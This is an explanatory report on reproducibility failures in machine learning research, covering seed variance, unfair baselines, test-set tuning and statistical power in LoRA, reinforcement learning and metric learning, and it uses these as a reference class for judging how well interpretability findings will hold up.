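# Machine learning's reproducibility failures and what they suggest about interpretability

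## What is a reproducibility failure in machine learning, and what is a reference class?

In machine learning, programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Much of the research proposes new learning methods, and researchers usually argue for a new method by showing that it scores higher than an older one on a shared test. Since about 2017, researchers in several areas of machine learning have rerun such comparisons and found that many published gains shrank or vanished. Interpretability, the attempt to explain what goes on inside trained models, shares many of its researchers, conferences and tools with the rest of machine learning, so these failures are one natural place to look for evidence about how well its findings will hold up.

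One method's advantage over another can disappear when each uses its best settings. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adapts a large language model to a new task with modest computing resources. It leaves the model's original weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Researchers have since published dozens of variants as improvements. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with plain LoRA and with MiLoRA, a variant that chooses different starting values for the added weights. When both methods used the same learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, MiLoRA scored 19.56% and LoRA 17.54%. The researchers then tried a range of learning rates for each method and compared the best results. LoRA reached 20.46% and MiLoRA 20.03%, so MiLoRA had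 led earlier because the shared learning rate suited it better.

A method can also appear to work by chance. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of methods for improving language models with their own output, includes a majority-voting method that raised accuracy by 4.0 points on the first run. In two more runs with different random seeds, it lowered accuracy by 2.8 and 1.0 points. The later runs used fewer test problems, but the reversal remained on the 175 problems shared by all three runs.

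### How researchers train, tune and compare a method

Training a neural network usually starts from random weights. The program works through the training examples in a random order, adjusting the weights a little at a time to reduce its errors. These random choices come from a generator that expands one starting number, the random seed, into a long random-looking sequence. A different seed gives different starting weights, a different order, and a slightly different final model. Fixing the seed makes a run easier to repeat but hides how runs with other seeds would have turned out. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, counts fixing the seed this way among the risky uses of seeds, and found risky uses in more than half of 85 papers on language processing.

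The differences can be large by the standards of the field. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained the same image classifier with 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Most runs scored between 89.5% and 90.5%, but the worst scored 89.01% and the best 90.83%, and computer vision researchers widely consider a gap of that size enough to justify publication. Picard worries that the field as a whole may be searching this many seeds by accident, because the big vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, researchers rerun their models many times while adjusting them, and reviewers favour high scores. Picard thinks many results are overstated as a result, but does not attribute recent progress in vision to luck.

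Researchers choose a model's hyperparameters, which are settings that are not learned in training, such as the learning rate, the number of training steps and the size of the network. They tune these settings by trying several combinations and keeping the best. Textbooks call for three separate sets of data: a training set to learn from, a validation set for choosing the settings, and a test set for one final measurement. The test set is needed because the best of thirty combinations wins partly by happening to suit the validation examples, so its score on those examples overstates how well it will do on new data.

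In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five datasets and chose among the same candidates twice, once using validation data and once using test data. Choosing on the test set inflated the average score of all 40 combinations of model and dataset, though in 35 of them by less than the ordinary variation between runs. Only 2 of the 40 changed rank when every model was chosen on the test set, but 18 overtook a rival when the rivals were still chosen on validation data. The experiment used a random search over thirty settings, and the researchers acknowledge that tuning by hand, where each trial builds on the last, could inflate scores more.

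The final comparison needs a benchmark and a baseline. A benchmark is a shared dataset with a task and a score that lets different groups compare their methods. A baseline is the existing or simpler method that the new one has to beat, and it is weak if the researchers chose, implemented or tuned it badly. In the LoRA example, the benchmark was a set of mathematics problems and the baseline was plain LoRA.

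### Four ways for a published gain to fail

The word "reproducible" covers much more than rerunning an experiment. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?*, reviewed 101 papers published since 2017 and sorted them into eight topics. About 17% dealt mainly with whether a different team can get the same results from the original code and data. The largest group, about 20%, dealt with how to decide which of two models is better, and others dealt with faulty labels, researchers' incentives, or keeping old software working. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, surveyed the competing definitions and settled on one that suits this report: a result is reproducible if independent researchers, following the original documentation, reach the same conclusion, even if their numbers differ.

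Four different faults can stop it from standing, and each needs its own remedy.

The simplest fault is that nobody else can rerun the experiment, because the code or data is missing or the description leaves out a step. Jessica Hullman (2021), in *What is a claim in ML-oriented research*, a post on a statistics blog, describes a 2018 challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce 95 conference papers. Only 32.7% of the reported attempts recovered most of the work. That figure is weaker evidence of false claims than it looks, since a missing file does not make a claim false. One commenter on the post said he often found good ideas in papers whose results he could not reproduce. Sharing code is the obvious remedy, but it does not fix the other three faults.

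A result can also change between runs. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested models that had been trained further to solve mathematics problems. One popular benchmark, the questions from a 2024 mathematics competition, has 30 questions, so a single question moves the score by more than three percentage points. Language models also pick their words partly at random, so even a finished model's score varies with the random seed. Over ten seeds, Open-RS1 averaged 28.9%, compared with 28.7% for the model it was supposed to improve on. DeepScaleR averaged 37.0%, and its advantage held up across benchmarks.

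More runs solve this problem, but halving the gain a researcher wants to establish quadruples the number of runs needed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that if a method's score varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of five points, establishing a gain of five points takes 16 runs of each method, three points takes 44, and two points takes about 99. The usual error bar can't replace these runs, because it reflects only which questions happened to be on the test. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a test of about 1,000 questions where that error was 3.4 points either way and the variation from retraining was roughly twice as large.

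More runs cannot fix an unfair comparison. The two-point gap between MiLoRA and LoRA came from three runs of each, with a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points, so more seeds would very probably have confirmed it. The comparison was unfair because both methods used the same learning rate, although they need different ones. Lee and colleagues found, for example, that another variant, PiSSA, works best at about a tenth of LoRA's learning rate. They checked 64 papers on LoRA variants, and 46 presented results at a single fixed rate. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), one variant beat LoRA by eleven points on a mathematics benchmark at a very low learning rate, but gains like this often disappeared when the comparison covered a wide range of settings. Some advantages may still be real, since Lee and colleagues mention a variant they did not test whose developers reported about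 two points over LoRA after a thorough search.

Finally, the score may not measure what the researchers claim. Someone who trains a model to do better on last year's competition problems normally wants to say that it has become better at mathematics. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that two models, II-Thought and FastCuRL, made modest gains on the 2024 competition that did not carry over significantly to the 2025 one. They took this as a sign that training had fitted the models too closely to the older benchmark. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the newer competition is just as short and its scores are just as noisy. But if they are right, only a different test could have exposed the problem, not more seeds or a better-tuned baseline.

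Unfair comparisons and misdirected scores fit Gundersen's definition a little awkwardly, because anyone who follows the documentation exactly will repeat the unfair comparison and get the same table. Raff and colleagues acknowledge such cases, in which strict reproduction succeeds but is meaningless because the experiment was wrong from the start. It still makes sense to count them as reproducibility failures, because readers concluded that one method is better than another, and that conclusion does not hold up when independent researchers test it properly.

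A separate literature covers other sciences that use machine learning as a tool. A leading fault there is data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training and makes predictions look better than they are. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, found such errors in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. They explicitly distinguish their survey from research on learning methods themselves, where the four faults above arise.

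### What interpretability researchers study

Developers design the process that trains a neural network, but they do not design what the network learns and mostly do not understand it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of mechanistic interpretability as understanding a network's internal mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. Much of the work examines activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes an input. Researchers call a direction or unit in these activations a feature if they take it to stand for one concept.

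A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept the researcher chose in advance. For example, to test whether a language model represents a noun's grammatical number, a researcher collects the model's activations for many labelled sentences and trains the probe to tell singular from plural. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues list this gap between correlation and causation among the open problems with probes.

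A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. To identify one, they divide the network into parts, propose what each part does, and then test the proposal, for example by disabling a part and checking whether the behaviour changes. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small model that had learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) in a surprising way, using Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only after taking the model apart.

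A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it also learns. Researchers don't need to list concepts in advance. After training the SAE, they look at the inputs that activate each direction and try to work out what it represents. The rewriting is inexact. When researchers replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million directions, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. SAEs are also trained networks, with their own seeds and hyperparameters.

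### Forecasting from a reference class

We can judge whether findings of this sort will last by examining them on their merits, or by using how similar research fared in the past as a starting estimate and then adjusting for whatever is special about the case. The set of similar past cases is the reference class. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the reasoning behind this kind of forecast after finding that people who concentrate on the details of their own plan tend to expect too much of it. For example, a builder who thinks through every stage of a renovation will usually predict an earlier finishing date than the record of comparable renovations supports.

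It is often unclear which cases count as "comparable". To estimate the chance that a particular aircraft will crash, an analyst could count crashes among all aircraft, among aircraft of the same make, or among those the same airline has flown in the last ten years. The aircraft belongs to all of these classes, but their crash rates differ, and the counts alone don't determine which rate to use. A narrower class is more relevant but contains fewer cases, and the narrowest contains only the aircraft itself. For interpretability, the candidates include young sciences in general, psychology, neuroscience, and the areas of machine learning where researchers have audited earlier methods by rerunning them under equal conditions. An analyst who wants a pessimistic forecast can probably find a class that supports one. The audited areas may also have higher failure rates than the field as a whole,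 if researchers mostly audit work they already suspect.

One reasonable way to choose a reference class is to ask whether the causes of its outcomes are also present in the new case. One cause is researchers' habits, such as running a single seed or copying settings from an earlier paper, which they carry into new work. Another is incentives, since Hullman notes that machine learning researchers have good reason to keep adjusting their own model but none to adjust the baseline, which they want their model to beat.

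A field's methods determine what can go wrong in its research. In Hullman's comparison, psychologists often fit a model to a small dataset to interpret its parameters, while machine learning researchers fit one to a large dataset to make claims about its performance on new data. Psychologists are tempted to adjust the stimuli or drop inconvenient data, and machine learning researchers are tempted to keep adjusting the model's settings. Interpretability may be closer to psychology in this respect than its tools suggest, because its researchers also make claims about what the parts of a fitted model mean.

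Practical use can also expose false results, since people who use a speech recogniser notice when it fails, whatever its benchmark score. A commenter under the same post recalls a friend in machine learning who saw no crisis, because nobody there believed a result until several laboratories had reproduced it. The commenter was not fully reassured, because in their view promotion committees care more about publication than about replication. Still, if the friend was right, false gains in machine learning are abandoned fairly soon, and they would last longer in a field where nobody has to rely on the result.

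## Why can the random seed decide a reinforcement learning result?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a number called a reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so that it collects more reward. Researchers have used this method to train agents to play Go and control simulated robots, and more recently to improve the reasoning of language models. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. Changing only the random seed can make a large difference to how well such an agent learns, and researchers have sometimes mistaken that difference for an improvement from a new algorithm.

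### How small differences grow

A reinforcement learning agent learns from the results of its own actions, so its training data can change with the seed, whereas an image classifier learns from the same photographs whatever the seed. If a simulated walker happens to stay upright for a few steps early on, it has some examples of walking to learn from, and its improved policy then produces more of them. A walker that keeps falling over has mostly examples of falling to learn from. Two runs that start out almost identical can therefore produce very different results.

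In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two common algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, changing only the seed. About 30% of the runs with PPO, one of the two algorithms, failed on a task where the agent has to swing up a pendulum. They also trained image classifiers 100 times each, and the middle 90% of scores never spanned more than 5% of the scoring range.

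The evidence suggests that chance events during training, rather than unlucky starting weights, decide the result. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, studied agents that learn to move simulated bodies from camera images. On a walking task, most of their 40 runs did well, but several had not improved halfway through training, and most of those never did. The researchers then started pairs of runs with the same weights and the same initial experience, and let everything after that vary. The scores within a pair were almost uncorrelated, so the outcome was decided later, perhaps by the noise added to the agent's actions or the order in which it revisited past experience.

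They traced many of the failures to one weakness in the network. Its last step squeezes each action into the range from -1 to 1. When the inputs to that step are very large, the agent always acts at full force, and small adjustments to the weights hardly change what it does, so learning stalls. All the runs seemed to begin in this state, and most escaped. Keeping the activations in the second-to-last layer at a fixed size, together with a few other changes, cut the average standard deviation across 21 tasks more than threefold and also raised the average reward. So some of the variation comes from fixable defects in particular algorithms. But Tanaka and Mahmood found that similar changes, which made PPO more consistent, did little for their other algorithm, SAC.

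Fixing the seed only hides this variation. *GzDRL* (2026), which presents a tool for training agents in a robotics simulator, reports that five training runs on a hovering task with the same seed produced identical agents, each scoring 18.43. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27.

### The 2017 experiments

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) tested four popular algorithms (DDPG, ACKTR, TRPO and PPO) on simulated bodies that learn to move. The researchers ran most conditions five times with different seeds. The table shows the average reward on four tasks, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

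| Task | DDPG | ACKTR | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5037 (3664 to 6574) | 3888 (2288 to 5131) | 1254.5 (999 to 1464) | 3043 (1920 to 4165) |
| Hopper | 1632 (607 to 2370) | 2546 (1875 to 3217) | 2965 (2854 to 3076) | 2715 (2589 to 2847) |
| Walker2d | 1582 (901 to 2174) | 2285 (1246 to 3235) | 3072 (2957 to 3183) | 2926 (2514 to 3361) |
| Swimmer | 31 (21 to 46) | 50 (42 to 55) | 214 (141 to 287) | 107 (101 to 118) |

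The intervals come from the bootstrap, which randomly resamples the collected scores, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the average varies. On HalfCheetah, DDPG scored 1,149 points more than ACKTR on average, but their intervals overlap widely. A researcher with these runs could not be confident which algorithm was better, though the two may still differ in performance. DDPG came first on HalfCheetah and last on the other three tasks, so the ranking also depended on the task.

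In its best-known experiment, "Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters" ran one algorithm, TRPO, on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed. It split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the variation inside each group, gave t = -9.09 and p = 0.0016, averaged over the whole of training. Both groups came from the same algorithm, but a p-value that low means that a gap this large would be very unlikely in that case.

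The experiment shows that an average of five runs can mislead badly, but not how often this happens. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and the researchers do not report how they chose theirs. If they split the runs at random and the test suited the data, they would have seen a p-value this low only about once in 600 attempts.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, came closer to measuring how often chance produces a false positive. They too found a "significant" difference (p = 0.031) between two sets of five runs that both used DDPG. They then took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups, and counted how often a test declared the groups different. A sound test at the usual threshold should do so 5% of the time. With five runs in each group, Welch's t-test did so slightly more often than that, and the bootstrap about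 10% of the time. A careful researcher with five runs per group will therefore get a false positive fairly rarely on any one comparison. But a paper with many comparisons is more likely to contain one, and Henderson and colleagues found that few reinforcement learning papers tested for significance at all.

In 2017, results depended on network size, reward scaling and the choice of implementation as well as the seed. On Hopper, PPO scored 2,790 when its policy network had two layers of 64 units and 61 when it had layers of 400 and 300. Multiplying the rewards by a constant, a common trick with DDPG, could stop the agent from learning on HalfCheetah if the constant was too small. Three published implementations of TRPO, run on HalfCheetah with the same settings, averaged 1,939, 834 and 205. A researcher could therefore report a ninefold improvement by comparing the strongest implementation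 with the weakest, even though both ran the same algorithm.

### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs depends on how large the real difference is compared with the variation between runs. A good approximation is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / Δ)²

where n is the number of runs of each method, σ is the standard deviation between runs, and Δ is the true difference between the methods. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Statisticians call that chance the power of the test.

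If the new method is better by exactly one standard deviation, the formula gives 15.7, which is where the 16 runs in *What Broke & Why* come from. Researchers also have to estimate σ from the same few runs, which raises the number needed to about 17. With only five runs of each method, the power falls to roughly 29%, so researchers would miss a real improvement of this size about seven times in ten. The improvements that pass the test also tend to look too large, because with five runs each, the measured gap must be almost one and a half times the measured standard deviation to count as significant.

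A difference of one standard deviation between two algorithms' scores is realistic in reinforcement learning. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) ran two leading algorithms, SAC and TD3, 192 times each on HalfCheetah, and SAC was better by 0.93 standard deviations. Across several statistical tests and differently shaped score distributions, they needed close to 20 runs to detect a difference of one standard deviation and more than 50 to detect half of that.

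In an example from their 2018 paper, five runs were too few to detect a difference between two variants of DDPG. The variants averaged 3,523 and 4,905, and the gap was not significant under Welch's test (p = 0.1). The researchers calculated that five runs had a 51% chance of missing a gap of that size, and ten runs a 19% chance. With ten runs, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and the difference was significant (p = 0.0037). They also warn against planning an experiment from a small pilot, because five runs can easily make the variation look smaller than it is. In one of their calculations, such an error makes seven runs seem enough when 17 are needed.

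Choosing which runs to report can distort a result more than having too few. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If two equally good methods both have a standard deviation of five points, a researcher who reports the best of five runs for one and the average for the other will find a gap of about 5.8 points on average. Reporting the best run for both removes this gap if their scores vary equally, but otherwise it favours the method whose scores vary more. Henderson and colleagues noted that it was not uncommon for papers to report only the top few of several runs.

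Real scores often don't follow a bell curve, so 1.16 is only a guide. A statistical test rejected a bell curve in about two thirds of Tanaka and Mahmood's experiments, and some algorithms' scores formed one cluster of successes and another of failures. If an algorithm fails 30% of the time, as PPO does on the pendulum, all five runs in a set of five would fail only about once in 400 tries, so a paper reporting only the best run would almost never reveal the problem.

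### Getting more from a few runs

Repeating every experiment 20 or 50 times often takes too much computing. Five runs on each of the more than 50 Atari video games in a standard benchmark took over 1,000 days of computing on a single graphics processor. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues therefore looked for ways to draw more reliable conclusions from three to ten runs.

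The researchers first measured the problem on Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows an agent only two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. Earlier papers had mostly used three or five runs and compared the median score across games. The researchers ran five well-known algorithms 100 times each, then drew small samples from those runs to imitate the published experiments. The medians varied so much between samples that an algorithm called DER may be better than one called OTR, although the published figures had put OTR ahead. A reliable median required 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers thought sufficient.

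Some of the apparent progress came from a change in scoring. Agents were usually scored at the end of training, but the published results for an algorithm called CURL used the highest score reached during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER, an older algorithm, the same way, its results were far better than those published for CURL.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommended replacing the median with the interquartile mean. With ten runs on each of 26 games, a researcher has 260 scores, each rescaled so that 0 matches random play and 1 matches an average human. The researcher discards the lowest 65 and the highest 65, then averages the remaining 130. An ordinary mean can be dominated by one game with very high scores, but the interquartile mean can't. The median has a different weakness, since an algorithm could score zero on nearly half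 of the games without changing it.

The second recommendation was to report an interval around that number, computed with a stratified bootstrap. For each game, the researcher draws ten scores at random from its ten runs, allowing repeats, and then computes the interquartile mean of all the draws together. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Sampling within each game keeps the balance of easy and hard games the same in every repetition, and pooling the games gives the method far more data than ten runs of one task. In the paper's tests, these intervals contained the true value about as often as they should with ten runs per game, but were too narrow with three.

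They also proposed plotting a performance profile, a curve that shows the fraction of runs that exceeded each possible score. If one algorithm's curve is higher everywhere, that algorithm is better at every level. Curves often cross, which shows that one algorithm does better on the games where scores are high and the other on the games where they are low, a difference that a single average would hide.

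When Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to published results on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated movement tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were reported to beat. They concluded that many of the reported improvements were spurious, though "unproven" may be fairer, since overlapping intervals are compatible with a real but modest gain. On another benchmark, several algorithms presented as improvements had only a 50 to 70% chance of outscoring the older method on a randomly chosen task.

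*Position* (2024), a later paper on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, tested bootstrap intervals under several ways of weighting the tasks and found them unreliable below about 100 runs per algorithm and task. That many runs would take at least 20 to 50 times more computing. Agarwal and colleagues checked their intervals on only one algorithm and one set of games, so their encouraging result at ten runs may not hold on other benchmarks.

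The new summary can also hide failed runs, which some readers most need to know about. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to running experiments, points out that a confidence interval measures uncertainty about the average, not how much individual agents differ. With enough runs, the interval becomes very narrow even if a third of the agents fail. The interquartile mean hides failures further because it discards the bottom quarter of runs. That is acceptable for ranking algorithms, but someone who plans to train one agent and put it in a robot should look at the failures. Tanaka and Mahmood suggest reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile on each task.

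### How widely researchers adopted the remedies

Researchers quickly adopted the new tools. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) used the software library that Agarwal and colleagues had released, and in 2026 Tanaka and Mahmood described the bootstrap interval around the interquartile mean as one of the most popular measures of uncertainty in the field. The general advice has also reached applied work. For example, *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) includes confidence intervals across seeds and explains why a plain average is not enough.

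Surveys are less encouraging, although neither of the two below counted use of the interquartile mean or the stratified bootstrap specifically. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) covers research on agents that learn to work together. Of its 75 main papers, 22 did not even state how many independent runs the researchers had made. *SoK* (2026) reviews 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity. In 38 of them (57.6%), the reviewers found no discussion of multiple runs or of variation between them, and only 22 (33.3%) combined multiple runs with a proper analysis. Cybersecurity researchers may follow the methodological literature less closely than reinforcement learning specialists do, so the 33.3% figure probably understates adoption in the core of the field. Still, nearly a decade after the 2017 experiments, many people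 were using the algorithms without these precautions.

Researchers use few seeds partly because each run takes a lot of compute, and faster simulators can help. *CRAX* (2026) introduces a simulator for training agents under safety constraints that is fast enough to make 20 seeds practical for every baseline on eight tasks. The 95% interval on the final score extended about 90% of the average in either direction with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first few runs happened to agree, so a researcher who stopped at three would have underestimated the uncertainty.

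Incentives are harder to change. Agarwal and colleagues expected researchers to be slow to adopt stricter statistics because these usually lead to more modest claims. They thought pressure from conferences and reviewers would be the more practical remedy.

### Seeds in language-model reasoning

Since 2025, many new reinforcement learning algorithms have been for language models. Typically, the model writes several answers to a mathematics problem, a program checks which are correct, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The model produces its own training data, as a simulated walker does, but it starts with considerable ability, so complete failures to learn should be rarer.

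The training seed affects which model training produces, and a separate evaluation seed affects that model's answers during the test. In their retests of reasoning models, Hochlehnert and colleagues varied only the evaluation seed. They tested nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points, with the largest variation on benchmarks of 30 or 40 questions. They recommend at least ten evaluation runs on tests that small. Running the same model on a different computing cluster also changed its score on a 30-question test by up to eight points.

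Under standard conditions, most of the models made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's small R1-Distill model were not significantly better than the original. These included the Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15%. DeepScaleR was the clearest exception. Its lead on the 2024 competition problems was about three times the uncertainty left after ten runs. Gains were also clearer when developers started from a model with little previous training in reasoning. A method called Oat-Zero raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, from 64.3% to 79.4%, far more than chance could explain. But the version that the model's own developers had trained to follow instructions scored higher still, at 82.9%.

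These retests used one finished model for each method, so they can't show whether training again would give an equally good one. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) reports results from three training seeds for Cue-GRPO, a method that changes how a standard algorithm, GRPO, rewards correct answers that the model rarely finds. In the main experiment, Cue-GRPO raised accuracy on competition problems from 7.6% to 8.6% when the model had one attempt. With the other two seeds, it was 0.1 and 0.5 points worse than GRPO. When the model had 256 attempts and needed only one correct answer, Cue-GRPO was ahead with all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points. A paper based only on the main run would probably have been wrong to claim a gain with one attempt.

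Agents that operate a computer can be much less stable. For one group of tasks in *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), success rates varied between training runs with a standard deviation of about 30 points. The researchers estimated that with this much variation, a real gain of 7.7 points would appear as a loss 33 to 44% of the time. An earlier draft of the paper concluded that no amount of training could teach their agent to click a certain button, after four methods had failed in all 14 attempts. When they repeated one of those methods with five seeds, the agent learned to click it in some runs, and in one set of tests the success rates ranged from 0 to 86%.

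Results have varied less between seeds in other experiments. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code with three seeds per setting. The standard deviation was below half a point for a model with 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1 point for one with seven billion, and the ranking of the settings never changed. In *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026), the new method beat its baseline by 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points with three seeds, giving a 95% interval from 1.64 to 4.65. Three runs were enough because the gain was about nine times the standard deviation. By the formula above, a gain of half a point would have required many more runs.

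Some papers on language models now include repeated training runs, but often as a check on a headline number that comes from a single run. *Learning Beyond What You Sample* (2026) separates chance in training from chance in evaluation, with three training runs and five evaluations of each, yet its main results use only the first training run. In *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), a study of visual Sudoku puzzles, the headline run was the best of three. The runs scored 58.6%, 57.9% and 58.1%, so reporting the average would have lowered the headline score by only 0.4 points, which is small next to the claimed gain of 17.6 points on the hardest puzzles.

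Several of the most widely shared results had a different problem, which was that their baselines were badly measured. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including some in which models improved even with random rewards. Most of the papers reported a score for the model before training that was well below its official score or its score on standardised tests. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the original model did when tested properly. In a version posted on the forum LessWrong, they argue that correcting the prompt and the settings used to generate answers could have produced such gains without any training.

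## How much did metric learning improve between 2006 and 2019?

Metric learning trains a network to give each image an embedding, a list of perhaps 128 or 512 numbers that serve as coordinates, so that similar images are close together. Image search and face verification use it because it also works for products and people that were not in the training data. Over more than a decade, researchers published many new methods, and the best reported accuracy was often more than double that of the oldest ones. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) retested the main methods under equal conditions, and most of the improvement disappeared.

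### The contrastive and triplet losses

Most of the new methods were new losses. A loss is the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. The contrastive loss, from 2006, works on pairs of images:

L = [d_p − m_pos]₊ + [m_neg − d_n]₊

Here d_p is the distance between two images of the same class, such as the same bird species, and d_n is the distance between two of different classes. The brackets with a plus sign mean that a negative value counts as zero. The first term penalises images of the same class that are further apart than m_pos, which programmers often set to 0. The second penalises images of different classes that are closer than m_neg. If m_pos is 0 and m_neg is 1, two images of the same species at a distance of 0.3 add 0.3 to the loss, and two images of different species at a distance of 0.8 add 0.2.

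The contrastive loss has a theoretical weakness, which is that it applies the same thresholds to every pair, although two species of sparrow look far more alike than a sparrow and a pelican. The triplet loss, also from 2006, compares distances instead:

L = [d_ap − d_an + m]₊

The triplet loss compares an image, called the anchor, with a second image of the same class at distance d_ap and a third image of another class at distance d_an. The loss is zero when d_an exceeds d_ap by at least the margin m. If m is 0.1, d_ap is 0.3 and d_an is 0.35, the loss is 0.3 − 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.05.

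Many later losses are variations on these two. Others, such as ArcFace (2019), which came from face recognition, treat training as classification and learn a reference point for each class. ArcFace pulls each embedding towards its class's reference point and requires an extra margin, measured as an angle.

### Where the published gains came from

Researchers usually tested new losses on three benchmarks. CUB200 has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, Cars196 has 16,185 photographs of 196 car models, and Stanford Online Products has 120,053 photographs of 22,634 products. Researchers trained on half the classes and tested on the other half. The most common score, Recall@1, is the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class.

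Some of the gains came from better networks. Researchers start with a network already trained to classify ordinary photographs, and Musgrave and colleagues tested three such networks before any metric learning. On CUB200, GoogLeNet scored 41.1% and the newer BN-Inception scored 51.1%. A researcher who used BN-Inception and compared the results with a rival's published GoogLeNet score therefore started with a ten-point advantage.

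*Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms*, an earlier audit by Fehérvári, Ravichandran and Appalaraju (2019), includes an example. Margin loss, a 2017 method, had a published score of 63.6% on CUB200 with the ResNet50 network, while a version of the triplet loss had 42.6% with GoogLeNet. When both used BN-Inception and embeddings of the same size, they scored 51.3% and 50.9%. With ResNet50, they scored 59.6% and 48.2%. The advantage of margin loss therefore depended on the network, and even with ResNet50 it was only about half as large as the published scores suggested.

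Other gains came from tricks that researchers left out of their papers. Most described a simple way of cropping the training images, but the code for some recent papers used a more elaborate method, which reduces overfitting by varying the size and shape of the crop. Musgrave and colleagues also found that the code for one 2019 paper froze some of the network's parameters during training. According to a comment in the code, this added two points on CUB200, but the paper did not mention freezing any parameters.

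Most researchers also did not use a validation set. They checked accuracy on the test set at regular intervals during training, reported the highest value, and tuned their hyperparameters on the same data.

Copied baselines probably did the most to exaggerate progress. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the very low scores for the two 2006 losses to a 2016 paper with a flawed implementation. The implementation used only N/2 pairs or N/3 triplets from a batch of N images, so it would have used 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32. It also set the triplet margin to 1, although the best value is usually around 0.1. Most later researchers cited the low scores, which saved work and may have looked more neutral than running the old losses themselves. As a result, one flawed implementation made years of new methods look good.

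### The results under equal conditions

Musgrave and colleagues trained every loss with the same network (BN-Inception), image processing and batch size. They tuned each loss with 50 rounds of Bayesian search, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings. Each round used four-fold cross-validation. They split the training classes into four groups and trained four networks, each on three of the groups, measuring accuracy on the group left out. Tuning one loss on one dataset therefore required training 200 networks. They then made ten final runs with the best settings and measured accuracy on the test classes.

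The table shows average Recall@1 for some of the losses, measured on 512-number embeddings that join the outputs of each run's four networks.

| Loss | Year | CUB200 | Cars196 | Stanford Online Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting network) | | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| ProxyNCA | 2017 | 65.7 | 83.6 | 75.9 |
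| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |

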